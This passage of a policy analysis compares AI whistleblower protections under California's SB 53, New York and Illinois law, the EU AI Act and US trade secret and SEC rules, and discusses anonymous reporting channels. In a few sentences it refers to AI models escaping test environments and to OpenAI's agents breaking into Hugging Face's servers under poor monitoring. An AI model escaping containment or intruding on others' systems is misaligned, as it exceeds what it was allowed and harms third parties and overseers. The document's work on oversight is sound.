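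The Act protects covered employees who report a danger before anyone is hurt, and critics go too far when they suggest otherwise. The Public Press reported that staff usually have protection only once somebody has been hurt. Most of the critical safety incidents listed in the Act do involve harm, but the Act uses that list to define which jobs make someone a covered employee. Those employees may report a danger, meaning harm that could still happen. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, sounded unsure when the newspaper asked whether it protected reports made before any harm, but the statute supports his answer: "I think it would be before or after."

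Rosenberg's complaint is stronger. An employee needs to show only that she had reasonable cause to see a material risk that 50 people would die, not prove that they will. But nobody can reliably estimate such a risk for a new model, and an employee deciding whether to endanger her career will want more certainty than the possibility that a court might agree with her.

The drafters have only partly explained the changes. Wiener told the Public Press that he couldn't recall the details, and his office declined to name the people and groups involved. His staff acknowledged that he had talked with TechNet, a trade group representing AI companies, and that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance". Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a group that co-sponsored the bill, gave the fullest explanation, saying that if too many people had these protections, more would use them unfairly, and that Encode took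 seriously the companies' fear of losing trade secrets.

Limiting protection to safety staff should produce better-informed reports, as LawAI concedes. But it is a crude way to protect trade secrets, because the people most likely to hold dangerous technical knowledge are on the safety team and are still protected. The Act also already keeps reports to the attorney general out of the public record. Many of the people who test models for safety are among the contractors who lost protection.

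Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, argue that the state could repair much of the damage through how it interprets the law. For example, the attorney general could announce a broad reading of "covered employee", which would reassure staff, though a court could later disagree.

### New York and Illinois

New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, seems to protect employees who report risks less than California's does. *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (Whistleblower Network News, 2025) describes an early draft that would have banned retaliation against people who reported a "substantial risk of critical harm". The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, contains no whistleblower protections, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*.

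In practice, staff in New York may be better protected than staff in California because New York's general whistleblower law is broader. Section 740 of the New York Labor Law covers reports of lawbreaking and of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It sets no minimum number of deaths, and according to LawAI, significant harm to even one person can be enough. Since 2022 it has also covered former employees and independent contractors, according to JD Supra's *As a New York employer, what do I need to know*.

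New York's 2022 changes also expressly protect people who report problems as part of their job, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Significantly Expands Whistleblower Protections Under Section 740* (2022). Some US courts have refused to protect such people, reasoning that they were just doing their work. The change matters a great deal to safety teams because, without such a rule, a company could argue that an engineer whose job is to find escapes wasn't blowing the whistle when she reported one.

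Under Section 740, employees are generally expected to tell their employer before they go to a public body. Hogan Lovells' *New York Dramatically Expands Whistleblower Protection Law With Sweeping Amendments* lists exceptions, including when the employee reasonably believes her supervisor already knows about the problem and won't correct it. The engineer in the example has met the requirement to tell her employer because she has told her manager. She would have two years to sue if the company punished her. The phrase "public health or safety" would be the weakest point in her case, because a model that broke into another company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, might threaten property and privacy without threatening anyone's safety.

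Illinois's *Public Act 0538* (SB 315) repeats the whistleblower section of California's SB 53 almost word for word, with the same limit to covered employees, the same catastrophic threshold and the same anonymous channel. SB 53 already requires this channel, including the monthly updates and quarterly summaries, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents it as an improvement on California's law.

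The Illinois section provides weaker remedies than the California law it is based on. It leaves out California's rules on attorneys' fees, the burden of proof and temporary orders, and the Act states that it creates no private right to sue over violations. An employee who wanted to sue her employer would probably have to rely on Illinois's general Whistleblower Act.

That older law protects any employee who tells a government agency or a supervisor about a practice that they believe in good faith to be a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". Good faith is an easier test to meet than reasonable cause, and the employee does not have to go to the employer first. The engineer would therefore be better protected under the older law than under the new one, even though the older law was not written with AI in mind.

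SB 315 also adds a sentence to the Whistleblower Act that forbids retaliation against an employee for disclosing, in good faith, any violation of the AI law. Most neighbouring provisions specify who must receive a report, but this one does not. Read literally, it could protect an employee who told a newspaper that her company had ignored its safety framework. Illinois lawmakers probably did not intend this, and a court might limit the protection to reports made to the usual recipients.

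### The European Union

The EU's general whistleblower law is the Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which each member state must implement through national law. It covers only reports of breaches in certain areas of EU law. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the Directive to breaches of that Act, so people who report them get the same protection as people who report, for example, breaches of EU product safety rules.

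This protection covers far more people than California's. The Directive protects employees, former employees, job applicants, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation over the report. LawAI notes that this could matter a great deal in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI and SB 53 protects only one of them.

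On 24 November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models, launched an online tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Office Launches Whistleblower Tool to Report AI Act Breaches*. The EU Whistleblower Directive's ban on retaliation did not automatically apply to these reports until 2 August 2026, the law journal eucrim reported. In the eight months between, people who used the tool had to rely mainly on the Office keeping their names secret.

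The tool is open to people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models, or to certain other AI systems that the Office supervises. They include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can report anonymously in any official EU language. They can also answer the Office's questions without identifying themselves (Law Society of Ireland, *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*). The Office confirms receipt within seven working days and tells the reporter within fourteen whether it can handle the case. Within three months, or six in exceptional cases, it tells the reporter what it has done.

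The EU's 2026 changes to the AI Act's timetable mainly concern high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and do not seem to have moved the date on which whistleblower protection began. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced that enforcement had started on 2 August as planned and listed the whistleblower tool among the means of supporting it. The delay could still affect whistleblowers indirectly, because people can't report a breach of a duty that doesn't yet apply.

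From the same day, the AI Office could demand documents, get access to models for testing, order companies to reduce risks and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. California's attorney general has no comparable power to order changes to a model when no law has been broken. A report to the AI Office is therefore more likely than one to the attorney general to reach somebody who can act on it.

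The engineer would still need to connect the escapes to the AI Act, because the Directive doesn't cover reports of danger alone. This should be easier than in California. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to keep their models secure, and repeated escapes suggest that the provider is failing to do so. The Directive also covers reasonable suspicions, including about breaches that are very likely but have not happened yet. The tool can be used for some reports that the law doesn't protect. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists "harmful practices" as well as suspected infringements as subjects for reports. An employee who described a harmful practice without linking it to a breach might get a reply from the Office but no protection against retaliation by her employer.

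Most of the engineers at the leading companies work in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco could probably use the EU AI Office's reporting tool if her company sold its model in Europe. But if the company fired her, she would probably have to rely on California law, and SB 53 doesn't list foreign regulators among the recipients of protected reports.

### Where the engineer's report is protected

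The table assumes that the engineer tells her manager about the escapes and then reports them to a government authority that the law in question recognises. "Danger" means she describes only the risk, and "breach" means she can also reasonably connect the escapes to a broken rule.

| Law | Engineer on a safety team | Other employee | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** (since January 2026) | Danger: yes, if she has reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe. Breach: yes | No, but see section 1102.5 | No |
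| **California, Labor Code 1102.5** | Breach only | Breach only | No |
| **New York, RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | No protections | No protections | No protections |
| **New York, Labor Law 740** | Danger: probably. Breach: yes | Danger: probably. Breach: yes |
| **Illinois, SB 315** (from January 2027) | As under SB 53, but with weaker remedies | Breach only, through the Whistleblower Act | Not clearly |
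| **Illinois, Whistleblower Act** | Danger: probably. Breach: yes | Danger: probably. Breach: yes | Not clearly |
| **EU, Directive through Article 87** (since August 2026) | Breach, including a reasonable suspicion of one | Same | Same |

A contractor in California has the least protection of anyone in the table, although more of the leading AI companies are there than anywhere else. The state could fix most of this by adding New York's wording to section 1102.5, so that the section protects everyone who works for an AI company when they report a substantial and specific danger.

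### The first lawsuit, and the missing figures

There is little evidence so far of how these laws work in practice. In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who now heads an AI safety think tank, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in a California state court. He claims that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Kim says he complained repeatedly that xAI was neglecting safety while it developed Grok. He feared that the chatbot would encourage discrimination and help spread information about weapons of mass destruction.

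SB 53 is unlikely to help Kim because it took effect in January 2026. He had left xAI the previous September, according to *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's reporting. His complaint seems to fit the older law, section 1102.5, better. *Ostrzegał przed Grokiem i miał stracić pracę. Były inżynier pozywa xAI* (Petryszyn, 2026) reports his argument that xAI's neglect of safety practically guaranteed that the company would act unlawfully. To be protected by section 1102.5, an employee has to present a safety warning as a warning about lawbreaking. That is easier when the warning is about discrimination, which many laws forbid, than when it is about a model that can provide too much information about weapons.

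California has not yet published figures on reports under SB 53. Under the Act, the attorney general must produce an annual, anonymised summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed, beginning on 1 January 2027. The summary will not include reports that staff make only to their own company. The AI Office does not appear to have published statistics on its tool either.

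OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Two OpenAI employees had reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring before the breach, and their case could serve as a test of the current law. They told people with authority over them, as SB 53 allows. But to be sure of its protection, they would have needed safety jobs and either evidence of a violation or good reason to expect a catastrophe, and the attack that followed injured nobody.

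## Who receives a report, and whether the reporter can stay anonymous

The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned about poor monitoring told executives, who had the power to fix the problem but wanted the tests to move fast. The open letter calls for each report to go to people outside the company as well, without revealing who sent it. Companies would rather receive reports first, through their own channels.

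### What different recipients can do

| Recipient | Expertise | Conflict of interest | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Manager** | Knows the system well | May have made the decision, and controls the reporter's career | Can fix small problems the same day |
| **Legal or compliance team** | Knows the rules but needs engineers to explain a technical concern | Works for the company, which its lawyers may have to defend | Can investigate, but seldom stop a test |
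| **Board** | Varies, and depends heavily on what executives tell it | Has duties to the company but is further from daily decisions | Can overrule or dismiss executives |
| **Regulator** | Varies between agencies | Has no product to sell | Strong if a law applies, weak if none does |
| **Independent recipient** | Can find an expert to suit each report | Little, if the company doesn't pay it | Can only advise, or speak publicly |

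A manager is often the best person to tell about an honest mistake. If an engineer finds that a test machine has an open connection to the internet, her manager may be able to close it in ten minutes. But if the manager opened the connection himself to save time, she needs someone else to report it to.

An independent recipient has the least reason to play down a danger, but also the least power to act on it. It would be most useful alongside a board or regulator that can act but lacks the expertise to judge technical claims. For example, a biologist could assess a report about biological weapons, and a security engineer could assess a report about an AI model escaping.

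A government office could have both independence and authority. In comments on a draft of the California report, LawAI recommended a designated state hotline or office for AI whistleblowers. It suggested that ensuring the government handles their information properly might matter even more than protecting them from retaliation. Protecting an employee's job does little good if her report sits unread in a general complaints inbox.

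### Sending a report to everyone at once

Saunders writes, "Trust is a poor way to relate to any corporation". In his example of a good process, an anonymous report goes at the same moment to every member of the board, to someone at a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission if the concern is relevant to it, and to an independent recipient, who is a technically trained employee of a government body that has expertise but no regulatory powers. The process therefore doesn't depend on one person's goodwill, as it does in his example of a bad process, the hotline to a single director who can recognise the caller.

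Sending a report to many people makes it harder to suppress. Suppose each recipient has a 50% chance of ignoring an awkward report. With one recipient, half of such reports are ignored. If eight directors and two outsiders decide independently, all ten will ignore the same report only about once in 1,000 times. In practice, directors talk to each other and share loyalties, so the two outsiders probably add more protection than several extra directors would.

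But each additional recipient is another person who could leak the report or work out who wrote it. If each of the ten has a 2% chance of doing either, the chance that at least one will is about 18%. A company could reasonably ask that the outsiders be few and that they accept a legal duty of confidentiality. Saunders considers it abuse for an employee to fill a report with unrelated intellectual property in the hope that somebody will leak it.

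The company would receive the report at the same time as outsiders and could send them its explanation the same day. This responds to another objection companies may raise, that outsiders would hear a concern before anyone had explained it to them.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project. Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to someone outside it. Beri and Baker spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, using interviews, news reports and academic sources to fill in 58 details. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, but none comes from an AI company.

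Beri and Baker's sample doesn't show that internal reports usually fail, because it contains only people who succeeded in exposing wrongdoing and became well known for it. It leaves out employees whose managers fixed the problem right away. But when an internal report does fail, each new attempt reveals the reporter's identity to more people inside the company. Saunders's process would reduce the need for repeated attempts.

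### From a promise to something the reporter can check

The simplest protection is a promise of confidentiality. The employee gives her name, and the recipient agrees not to share it without good reason. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), since replaced, OpenAI promised to treat concerns confidentially "to the extent possible" and forbade staff to try to identify anyone who reported anonymously. Such a ban is worth having, but the people most tempted to break it may be senior enough to escape punishment.

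An employer can hire an outside firm to run its hotline. The reporter calls the firm or fills in its web form, and the firm forwards her report to the employer without her name. *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018) found that more than 90% of the companies it studied outsourced their hotlines. The employer doesn't hold the phone records, but it is the firm's customer. The reporter can't tell whether the firm stores her phone number or internet address, or what it would do if the employer asked for them.

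A two-way anonymous mailbox gives the reporter login details so that she can return to read investigators' questions and reply. Without it, an investigator who needs another fact may have to close the case. However, reporters returned to only 31% of anonymous reports at the median organisation in NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), which covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. NAVEX sells these systems and runs Anthropic's reporting channel, so it has no obvious reason to understate the figure.

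Outside experts can read the code of an open-source submission system and look for hidden ways of recording who uses it. One example is GlobaLeaks, which newsrooms and non-profits use to receive information anonymously. AIWI runs its own copy for a service called Third Opinion. People can reach it only through Tor, a network that hides a visitor's location from the website by passing internet traffic through several computers. According to AIWI's *Third Opinion*, the service doesn't store email addresses, so users have to log in again to check for replies.

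Published code isn't enough to make a reporting process "verifiably" anonymous, as the open letter asks, because the reporter can't tell whether the server is running that code or an altered copy. Trapp's *Selfhood in the Shadows* describes one possible solution, which Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab explored with Psst, a non-profit that helps whistleblowers in technology companies and government. Some processors have a sealed area whose contents even the server's owner can't read. Before sending anything, the reporter's device can check which program is running there. She would still have to trust the processor's manufacturer, and some of these processors have had security flaws.

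A reporter is safer still if the company never receives information that identifies her. An employee who uses Tor on her own computer, over a café's network, doesn't have to rely on her employer's promise not to try to identify her. She loses this protection if she writes the report on a work laptop, because the company may be able to see her screen. Psst tells visitors to leave its site if their device has any work software installed.

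### What the report itself gives away

This technology doesn't help if the report's contents reveal who wrote it. Suppose an anonymous employee describes a worrying test result that 12 people saw. She adds that a vice-president dismissed it at a meeting, which three of the 12 attended. Anyone who knows who saw the result and who was at the meeting can narrow the possible authors down to three. If only one of the three objected at the meeting, the company will probably guess who wrote the report.

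The two OpenAI employees would have had this problem if they had used the anonymous hotline after their executives turned them down. Staff therefore need to know about an anonymous channel before they raise a concern openly. The usual advice to talk to a manager first makes it harder to stay anonymous later.

If the reporter left out the meeting, she would again be one of 12 possible sources. But then the recipient wouldn't learn that a vice-president had dismissed the result, which may be the most important part of the report. An independent recipient can help, because somebody outside the company usually doesn't know who attended which meeting. The reporter could tell the recipient everything, and the recipient could remove the identifying details before questioning the company.

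Writing style can also identify an author. AIWI suggests that people rewrite their questions with an AI model running on their own computer. It also asks them to consider whether a knowledgeable colleague could guess who sent the question.

If the company guesses who wrote an anonymous report, the reporter may be worse off than if she had signed it, because in a retaliation case the company could claim it never knew she wrote it. Some whistleblowers go public partly for this reason. Beri and Baker note that a public identity makes retaliation easier to spot, which might deter it.

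Psst tries to hide the first person to report in a group by holding their report, encrypted, in an online "safe" until somebody else submits a similar one about the same organisation. The design Trapp describes splits each encrypted report into fragments and stores them on servers run by different bodies. When enough matching reports arrive, the servers release the fragments, and the chosen recipient can reassemble and read the reports. Until then nobody can read them, including Psst's staff. Trapp's lab has built a working prototype.

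Because the safe waits for a match, it doesn't reveal a problem that only one witness is willing to report. Suppose that three people know about a danger and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. There is a 49% chance that at least one of them will report it, but only about a 10% chance that at least two will. Each person would need about a 50% chance of reporting to the safe for it to reveal as many dangers as an ordinary channel. The safe suits an employee who would otherwise say nothing, but it doesn't suit an urgent warning, such as one about a test that starts tomorrow. Psst also lets people send their information straight to its lawyers.

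A recipient also needs some assurance that an anonymous reporter really works at the company. Trapp's lab has a prototype for this too. The tool gives the employee a random shopping list, which she emails from her work address to her personal one. Her company's mail server automatically adds a digital signature, as it does to its other outgoing mail. She uploads the email to the tool, which checks the signature to confirm that the message came from the company, and the list to confirm that she sent it herself and isn't reusing someone else's old email. She then receives a credential that proves she has a company email address. Whoever runs the tool might still be able to see that address, so she would have to trust them with it.

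### Making every visit look the same

An employee's contact with an outside body can itself reveal her as a whistleblower. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) address this problem for treaties between countries. They worry that a government hiding a forbidden AI project could watch its staff on video or tamper with their computers, so that even Tor would not be safe. They suggest that staff regularly visit a nearby building secured by the inspectors, where each can talk in private. Every visit would last the same time, so that a whistleblower would not stand out by staying longer than her colleagues.

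An AI company could use the same method with an independent recipient. If 300 staff working on safety and security each made a 20-minute visit every three months, the visits would take 400 hours a year, about a fifth of one full-time job. Most people would have nothing to report and could read a book, but their visits would hide who was making a report.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that it would be impractical to send everyone from a company with around 100,000 employees, such as Amazon's cloud business. Inspectors could instead meet only the most relevant staff, but then they would have to check that the company had sent the right people. Inspectors might also press these staff for secrets unrelated to safety. To prevent this, the two sides could agree in advance on the questions inspectors may ask, and forbid them to take copies of models or code.

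The plan is more elaborate than most companies need at present, since few employees have reason to fear that their employer has tampered with their personal computer. But any company could adopt a simpler version by asking everyone on a safety team to send the independent recipient a short confidential form each month, even if most of them wrote "nothing to report". Because everyone would send a form, sending one wouldn't suggest that a person had a concern.

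### Who could receive reports today

No existing organisation fully meets the letter's description of an independent recipient, but several do part of the job.

AIWI's Third Opinion service helps people decide whether they have anything to report. An employee submits a question that contains no confidential information and doesn't identify her employer. AIWI's staff refine the question with her in an anonymous call, find suitable experts and pass on their answers. The process can take several weeks. In AIWI's example, an employee wants to know whether it matters that his company doesn't publish its safety test results. AIWI has him ask a general question about when any AI company should publish such results.

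Tom gets an informed opinion without breaking his confidentiality agreement, but the experts haven't seen his company's tests, so they can't tell him whether those tests are adequate. AIWI doesn't act on a question without the employee's consent, and it deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity. It also tells users that it can't guarantee complete security.

Psst can hear the confidential details because lawyers have a duty to keep their clients' secrets. According to AIWI's guide to support organisations, first consultations with Psst's lawyers are privileged and can be anonymous, and Psst decides case by case whom to help. The lawyers can advise an employee which authority to approach. If two people have deposited similar concerns and both agree, Psst can put them in touch, as TIME explained when the safe launched in January 2025.

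Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* reported in August 2025 that Psst had five employees and a network of outside lawyers. Jennifer Gibson, one of its founders, told the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) that Psst had received roughly 100 requests for support in its first year, including submissions from 55 employees to a test version of the safe. Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security, used Psst and later sued Meta, WhatsApp's owner, for allegedly ignoring major security flaws.

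Psst's lawyers work for the whistleblower, so a company has little reason to accept them as neutral judges of a report. They also need technical help to assess complicated reports. AIWI's *Contact Hub* says whistleblowers can ask a support organisation to bring in AIWI's experts. If Psst and AIWI routinely worked together, they would come closer to what the letter describes, though a company would still have no obligation to answer their questions.

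Government AI institutes look like better candidates. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation employ people who test advanced models, and neither is a general regulator of AI companies. They closely match the technical government body in Saunders's example. But neither seems to run a dedicated channel for reports from company staff. They also need companies' cooperation for some of their access to models, which might make them reluctant to embarrass a company. The EU's AI Office has an anonymous channel and can demand documents, but it is a regulator and deals mainly with breaches of EU law.

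Giving one of these institutes a small reporting office with a legal duty of confidentiality would probably be the quickest way to create an independent recipient. Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office accept anonymous reports online or through a lawyer, protect its computers against intruders and advise people who are unsure whether they have a case.

They also stress that it needs enough staff. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year, and critics say that only 30 to 50 people sift through them, which would be at least about 500 tips each. An office for AI companies would receive far fewer, but each might take an expert days to assess.

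### Evidence on internal hotlines

Companies can fairly reply that many internal channels work. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), which AIWI cites in its campaign, used NAVEX's records and linked more internal reports to fewer and smaller fines and lawsuits.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) gives figures from an earlier version of the research. Companies whose use of their internal reporting system was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. The researchers found no evidence that companies with busier internal systems were reported to regulators more often, which should reassure executives who fear that a good hotline encourages staff to complain elsewhere.

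These are correlations, so the hotlines may not have caused the savings. A well-run company might both encourage its staff to speak up and give people fewer reasons to sue. But a company with more misconduct should receive both more reports and more lawsuits, so the fact that lawsuits fell as reports rose is some evidence that the hotlines helped.

The study is less informative about AI safety. Human resources problems such as harassment and discrimination made up 54.9% of the reports, while 8.1% were about workplace safety. Dealing with a warning about a dangerous model may mean delaying a product, which is rarely true of a harassment complaint.

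Soltes tested hotlines by sending nearly 250 companies four made-up inquiries, about false accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination, and asking what he should do. More than 90% of the companies replied in good time. But one company in five had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line or an email address that didn't work.

A company may also reply quickly without fixing the problem. Soltes quotes an audit manager at ADT, a home security company, who said ADT had received more than seven calls over two years about what turned out to be a single theft scheme. Nobody had investigated the calls properly, and the thefts cost ADT more than $100,000. If it had followed up on the first call, it might have lost only $7,000.

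Regulators could test AI companies' hotlines in the same way, by reporting imaginary safety concerns. They would learn whether each hotline worked and whether the person answering could recognise a serious technical problem.

### Are anonymous reports harder to check, and easier to abuse?

The practical argument against anonymity is that it can prevent investigators from interviewing the reporter. NAVEX's figures give this some support. In 2025, the median organisation at least partly confirmed 34% of its anonymous reports and 50% of its named reports. The true gap may be wider, because NAVEX excludes reports with too little information to investigate, and anonymous reports are probably more likely to lack it.

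Even so, a third is far more than the one in 500 needed to justify a $20,000 check in the earlier example. A company that refuses anonymous reports also can't assume that it will receive the same reports with names attached. At the median organisation, 55% of reports were anonymous, and many of the people who made them would presumably have kept quiet if they'd had to give their names.

Beri and Baker's sample seems to suggest that whistleblowers care much less about anonymity, since only four of the 30 sought it. But famous whistleblowers are mostly people whose names we know, and Beri and Baker themselves warn against applying this figure to whistleblowers in general. They do show why someone might want to stay anonymous. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. (They give a range because the sources didn't always settle the question.)

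All four who sought anonymity had it at first, but Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, who had leaked US government secrets, later lost it. The source of the Panama Papers, a huge leak of records about offshore companies, hid their own identity and remained anonymous. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that an anonymous source can provide a great deal of evidence that others can check.

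Many AI safety concerns are about a system and can be checked without relying on the reporter's word. If somebody reports that a test environment can reach the internet, an engineer can try the connection without knowing who sent the report. A claim that an executive dismissed a warning is much harder to check without witnesses. NAVEX's figures fit this pattern, with organisations confirming 69% of reports about product quality and safety and 32% of reports about discrimination. The product reports were also less often anonymous (18% against 40%), but if anonymity lowers the chance of confirmation by 16 percentage points, that difference would explain only about four of the 37 points between the two confirmation rates.

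Anonymity makes it easier to lie, because a person who invents an accusation has less to fear. At least a third of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers seem to have held a grudge, and anonymous reporters may hold grudges too. Stubben and Welch also mention the worry that employees will file reports to protect themselves from dismissal, but this applies mainly to reports with names. To be protected, an employee who reported anonymously would have to prove that she wrote the report and that her employer knew.

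A company can limit the harm from false reports by checking the technical claim before it accuses anyone. It has less excuse for discouraging anonymous reports altogether, as 13% of the companies in Soltes's study did. Companies were more likely to do this if regulators had recently punished them or if their characteristics suggested weak internal controls, and staff at such companies probably had more to report than most.

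## What an employee may reveal: trade secrets and other confidential information

OpenAI and the signatories of the open letter accept that a company may protect its trade secrets. When OpenAI published its first whistleblowing policy, it said it distinguished between "raising concerns and revealing company trade secrets". The dispute is about everything else a company keeps private, such as test results, internal arguments and decisions to launch a product.

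### Matching information to audiences

Saunders separates confidential information from public facts and personal opinions. He treats trade secrets as confidential information that would help another organisation copy a system. He also says which kind of information each of the letter's principles covers, which gives the following rules.

| Information | Board, regulators and independent recipient | The public |
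|---|---|---|
| **Public facts and personal opinions** | Always | Always (principle 1) |
| **Confidential information that is not a trade secret** | Yes, if it relates to a concern (principles 2 and 3) | Yes, if it relates to a concern (principle 3) |
| **Trade secrets** | Yes, if they relate to a concern (principle 2) | Only after other processes have failed, or if no adequate process exists (principle 4) |

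A company should never punish someone for criticism based on public information. Saunders says a company would violate this principle if, for example, it fired an employee over a research paper that criticised the AI industry and used only public sources.

Companies have the most reason to dislike the last row. Saunders counts trade secrets as confidential information, and he applies the fourth principle to "all" confidential information related to a concern. An employee whose reports led to no action could therefore give even a design secret to a newspaper, if she could not explain the danger without it. He adds that nobody should ever need this option if the other processes are fair and responsive.

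Saunders's definitions also leave a gap. A list of the questions that got a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon would not help a competitor copy the chatbot, so he would class it as ordinary confidential information, which the third principle lets staff publish. The only restraint in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* is its general advice to "avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily". A company could reasonably insist on treating such a list at least as strictly as a trade secret.

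### The immunity in trade secret law

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue in federal court over the theft of trade secrets. Late in the drafting, Congress added an exception for whistleblowers, which the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke says was meant to stop employers from bullying them with the threat of such a lawsuit.

The exception is section 1833(b) of title 18, among the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* provisions. It gives a person immunity from criminal and civil liability under any federal or state trade secret law if she meets three conditions:

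- she discloses the secret to a federal, state or local government official, directly or indirectly, or to a lawyer;
- she does so in confidence;
- her sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

She may also include the secret in a court document filed under seal, which keeps it from the public. If she sues her employer for retaliating over such a report, she may give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case on similar terms. Contractors and consultants have the same immunity as employees, although California's SB 53 does not cover them.

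The condition about lawbreaking excludes many of the warnings the open letter was written to protect. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous but can't connect the danger to any law gets no immunity, even if she tells only the attorney general.

That condition has become easier to meet, at least in California, which sued OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards or monitoring, in violation of state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. An employee who saw similar testing elsewhere could now plausibly suspect the same violations. The immunity requires only a suspicion, so she would not have to wait for a court to accept the state's argument, but a win for OpenAI would make her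 suspicion harder to defend.

The list of recipients excludes journalists, academics and non-profits, so an independent recipient of the kind the letter proposes would qualify only if it were part of an American government body or the employee's own lawyer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would qualify because its staff are federal officials. The UK's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office would not, which is another reason for employees in the US to be careful about what they send to the EU office.

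Immunity from trade secret claims doesn't protect an employee's job, so a company could still fire her. The immunity provision also doesn't mention claims for breach of contract, so the company could still sue her under her confidentiality agreement. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, see some chance that courts would refuse to enforce such an agreement against a genuine whistleblower. The immunity doesn't excuse unlawful access. An engineer who reports a memo that her manager sent her is much safer than one who broke into a restricted folder to find it.

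Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* describes a decision from March 2018, almost two years after the Act became law. After a company dismissed a manager, she sued it for discrimination. The company countersued, partly because she had kept documents containing trade secrets and given some to her lawyer. The court held that the Act's immunity covered what she had given the lawyer, but only after the company had sued her over it.

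Employers must mention the immunity in any contract with an employee that governs trade secrets or other confidential information, or have the contract refer to a policy on reporting suspected violations. An employer that does neither can still sue the employee, but it can't collect extra damages or its legal fees from her.

Most whistleblowers face little risk of prison. The general crime of trade secret theft carries a sentence of up to ten years, but prosecutors must prove that the person intended to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and knew or intended that this would harm the owner. An engineer who sells a design to a competitor is far more likely to meet those conditions than one who warns a regulator.

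### Rule 21F-17 and the complaint about OpenAI

Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011, forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements or other means to impede reports to the SEC about possible violations of securities law. According to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026), the ban applies to "any person", so it covers private companies too. But the rule protects only contact with the SEC, and a failed safety test concerns the SEC mainly if the company has misled investors about it.

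The SEC interprets the rule strictly. Troutman Pepper Locke's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) describes a settlement in May with Foot Locker, the shoe retailer. About 148 departing staff had signed agreements that allowed them to report to the SEC but made them give up any reward for doing so. In the SEC's view, the clause broke the rule whether or not Foot Locker enforced it. The company had removed the clause before the SEC contacted it, but still paid $148,000, about $1,000 for each person who signed.

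A general promise to respect whistleblowers' rights may not fix a clause that undermines them. The investment firm Two Sigma made departing staff disclose complaints they had already filed, while assuring them that they could file others later. The National Law Review reports that the SEC found this assurance inadequate because it covered only future complaints. Companies have settled every case of this kind, so no court has yet decided whether the SEC interprets its rule correctly.

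In June 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to apply the rule to their company. Their lawyers followed up on 1 July with a letter to its chair, Gary Gensler. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* says the letter called for swift and aggressive enforcement. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for disclosures to the SEC, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*. Their lawyers argued the agreements might also violate the Defend Trade Secrets Act. According to Transformer, the agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators, but OpenAI insisted it had never tried to prevent such disclosures.

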